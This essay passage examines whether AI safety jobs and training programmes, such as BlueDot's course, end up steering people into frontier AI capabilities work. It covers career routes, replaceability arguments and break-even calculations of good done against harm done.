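The most direct route starts when a company turns someone down for a safety job and offers a different one. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles. It doesn't name the companies or say how often this happened, and there seems to be no public account by such an applicant. But 80,000 Hours advises many people who apply to these companies, so it is well placed to hear of these cases.

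A job seeker on LessWrong wrote that they were having trouble finding a safety job, particularly outside the United States, and were considering joining an AI company instead. They hoped to contribute to safety there, or to return to the field later as a more experienced engineer. They wanted to avoid advancing capabilities and ruled out research on OpenAI's next large model, but were unsure about building OpenAI's user interface, working on infrastructure at a smaller developer such as Cohere, or joining a hedge fund that invests in AI. The post is one of the clearest accounts of how a shortage of safety jobs could push people into other work, because the job seeker wanted a safety job and was considering AI companies only as a substitute. This was still a plan, and the discussion doesn't include what they eventually did.

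One respondent advised the job seeker to build products with existing models and to avoid even interface and infrastructure work at companies that advance capabilities. Another proposed that safety organisations hire far more people than they need, to keep them out of capabilities work. A third objected that this would reward people for threatening to go into capabilities, and that some would train for that work just to be paid not to do it. The proposer suggested paying slightly less than people could earn elsewhere. That would remove much of the temptation, but hiring 100 people at $250,000 each would still cost $25 million a year. Safety organisations also already lack enough senior researchers to supervise their junior ones.

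A job can also change after someone has accepted it. Ellen pointed out that managers can assign safety researchers work they never signed up for, and that those who refuse risk losing their jobs. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time preparing its Gemini model for release, but could not confirm it. A better-documented case is OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. The company dissolved the team after several of its senior members resigned in 2024. Anyone who stayed had to find other work there, some of which may have been on capabilities. The listing that 80,000 Hours removed in 2023 is a small example of the same problem, because the job had apparently shifted towards capabilities work before anyone had taken it.

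Others may stay because of the pay, which AI companies often structure to reward staying, at least for the first few years. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees therefore stay longer than they think they should. People who gradually adopt their colleagues' views may stay too. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends outside the company and to be financially prepared to leave, and in 2023 it suggested saving 6 to 12 months' expenses. It doesn't describe an individual case. Cases of people adopting their colleagues' views are hard to document, because someone who has changed their mind under social pressure will usually think they were persuaded.

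Only the first of these routes depends on a shortage of safety jobs. People whose jobs change, or who get used to a high salary, already have jobs, so more vacancies elsewhere would help only if they were willing to take one.

### Moves in the other direction

People also leave frontier AI companies for independent safety work. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives two examples from OpenAI. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Given their roles at OpenAI, neither is a clear case of leaving capabilities work, but their careers show that a job at a frontier AI company can lead to influential safety work elsewhere.

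Some safety staff leave the companies without obviously moving to safety work elsewhere. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned and published a letter warning that the world was in danger. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to act on one's values. Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, joined Anthropic from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he had led a team studying how much was at stake in powerful AI. He already had a secure job, so a shortage of safety jobs can't explain his move.

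The largest reported move took place inside a company. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that about 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy, more than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the whole company earlier that year. Not all of the engineers became safety workers, since privacy mostly concerns customers' data and reliability can simply mean keeping a service running. But an engineer who moves from building products to protecting models from theft has probably gone from capabilities work to an AI safety role without changing employer. A survey that recorded only employers would miss that change and any later move back.

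### Influence from within and borrowed credibility

Much of the case for joining a frontier AI company rests on access. Its staff can study models that outsiders can't yet use, with more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Those who write the company's safety rules can work directly with the people who have to follow them. 80,000 Hours also thinks a careful company could influence the others, and cites Anthropic's 2023 policy on when it would be safe to train and release more powerful models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year.

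Individual employees may have some influence too. OpenAI staff have objected to the company's political activities, and 80,000 Hours credits them with getting it to clarify its position and make some commitments. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that capabilities staff might have more influence than safety staff, because they see more of what the company is developing and managers can less easily dismiss a warning from an engineer than one from someone whose job is to raise concerns. The commenter also expected safety-minded employees to blow the whistle if a company came close to building something dangerous. Ellen replied in 2024 that no researcher seemed to have done so yet, and that waiting until the danger was close would leave too little time to act. 80,000 Hours advises against joining a company mainly to change its culture, because people who try often make no difference.

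The main argument against joining a frontier AI company is that doing so will speed up AI progress and leave less time to prepare. The size of this effect depends on the job. 80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models speeds up progress most, while fine-tuning existing models and building products with them matters less. But this other work still speeds up progress, because better products attract investment that companies can spend on larger models.

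Some people answer that slower progress could be more dangerous. If AI research slowed down while computer chips kept getting cheaper and more plentiful, researchers could later combine better methods with a large supply of chips, and AI might improve so suddenly that nobody had time to react. Ellen replied that chip makers expand production to meet AI companies' demand. If so, slowing the companies down would also slow the growth of computing power, at least in part.

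Recruits can also give a company credibility. Ellen argued that employing well-known safety researchers helps a company attract idealistic engineers, influence politicians and reassure customers. A careers adviser adds to that credibility by presenting jobs there as a way to do good. Nobody has measured the effect, and it has presumably shrunk as the companies have become famous. Former employees may also lose some credibility, because a government or an independent testing organisation might hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company it has to judge.

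### Replaceability when engineers are scarce

People who take capabilities jobs sometimes argue that they do no harm because someone else would have done the work anyway. The commenter on Ellen's post used this argument to defend safety-minded people in capabilities jobs, who do the same work as anyone else but care more about the danger. But the commenter also argued that a safety researcher who turns down a company job will be replaced by someone less skilled. If that is also true of capabilities jobs, the company makes faster progress with the safety-minded engineer than with the replacement.

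80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway, for similar reasons. It argues that a job offer suggests the company expects better work from this person than from the next candidate, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the company would like to employ both. It adds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if others will.

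The excuse that someone else would take the job anyway is weaker if the runner-up goes to another AI company. The company that is hiring gains only the difference between its first and second choices. But if engineers are scarce, another AI company soon hires the runner-up, a third company that would have hired that person hires somebody else, and so on. The industry as a whole then gains nearly a full worker.

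Economists can estimate the size of this effect from how people respond to pay. If companies cut the number of engineers they want by *d* per cent when pay rises by 1 per cent, and the number of engineers willing to do the work rises by *s* per cent, one extra engineer adds about

*d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

engineers to the industry. The extra engineer slightly lowers pay, so companies hire more people and a few others leave for different work. Scarce engineers are those whose number hardly rises with pay, so *s* is small. With invented values of 1.5 for *d* and 0.5 for *s*, each new engineer adds 0.75 of an engineer, and the replaceability excuse covers only a quarter of the harm. If companies never hired more people when pay fell, *d* would be zero and the excuse would be complete for equally able engineers. Frontier AI companies recruit so heavily that the first case is probably closer to the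 truth, although individual teams do have fixed headcounts.

Ellen objected more broadly that people can also refuse such jobs together. If the whole AI safety community openly refused to work for these companies, the refusal would signal to the public that something was wrong and might make recruitment harder. Ellen would rather see the companies hire less talented people. A job board with a large audience might have that effect through its policy, though a single applicant can't.

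Another argument for taking these jobs is that so many people already do the work that one more makes little difference. An expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by only 1/6,000. If 6,000 researchers would otherwise take ten years to build a dangerous system, and progress is proportional to their number, one more would bring it forward by about 15 hours. The expert thought that what the person learned could help safety much more than this speed-up would harm it. 80,000 Hours considers the argument reasonable but is wary of it, because people could use similar reasoning to justify almost any harmful job.

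### A break-even sum

Suppose a training programme adds 20 people to AI safety and causes 5 others to enter capabilities work. If each safety worker does an amount of good *g* and each capabilities worker an amount of harm *h*, the programme's net effect is

20*g* − 5*h*.

This is negative only if *h* is more than four times *g*. The 20 is the number of people BlueDot says its 2022 course redirected. The 5 is an assumption, because nobody has counted how many people a programme sent into capabilities work. Five people would be about 2 per cent of the 219 whom BlueDot did not find working full-time on safety.

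The table gives the break-even point for other numbers. The programme does more harm than good if the harm done by one capabilities worker, divided by the good done by one safety worker, is above that point.

| People added to AI safety | 2 enter capabilities | 5 enter capabilities | 10 enter capabilities | 20 enter capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
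| 40 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

People's estimates of *h* and *g* differ even more than these numbers do. The MATS representative guessed that 100 capabilities researchers cancel out one safety researcher. On that guess, a programme that added 20 people to safety would have to send 2,000 into capabilities work before it did net harm. But if ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, a ratio of four per person means that all capabilities workers together do 40 times as much harm as all safety workers do good. A pessimist who thinks that the safety field prevents less than one-fortieth of that harm, or 2.5 per cent, should therefore expect the programme to make things worse, at least if new workers resemble existing ones.

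The 20 and the five also have to be counted as net additions. If other applicants would have filled the 20 safety posts nearly as well, the people who took them may have added the equivalent of only six workers to the field. The five who joined AI companies added 3.75, by the earlier estimate of 0.75 each, so the break-even ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. Scarce safety jobs and plentiful capabilities jobs therefore make a recruitment programme look worse, even if nobody rejected by a safety organisation went into capabilities. More safety posts with good supervision would raise the ratio again, because fewer of the 20 would displace someone else.

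Differences in ability can change the result just as much. If one of the 20 does ten times as much good as a typical safety worker, the group does as much good as 29 typical workers, and the ratio rises from 4 to 5.8. If instead one of the five does ten times the typical harm, the ratio falls to 1.4.

The calculation also leaves out people who would have entered AI safety anyway but did so sooner because of BlueDot's course. There were 85 of them. If the course saved each of them six months, which is another assumption, it added 42.5 years of safety work. Over ten years, the 20 redirected people would contribute 200 years of safety work and the five capabilities workers would contribute 50 years of capabilities work, so counting the time saved raises the ratio of safety to capabilities work from 4 to about 4.9.

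People may also change jobs again during those ten years. If two of the five capabilities workers move to safety after two years, the totals are 216 years of safety work and 34 of capabilities work, a ratio of about 6.4 without counting the time saved. If all five stay in capabilities and five of the 20 safety workers join them after five years, the totals are 175 and 75, a ratio of about 2.3.
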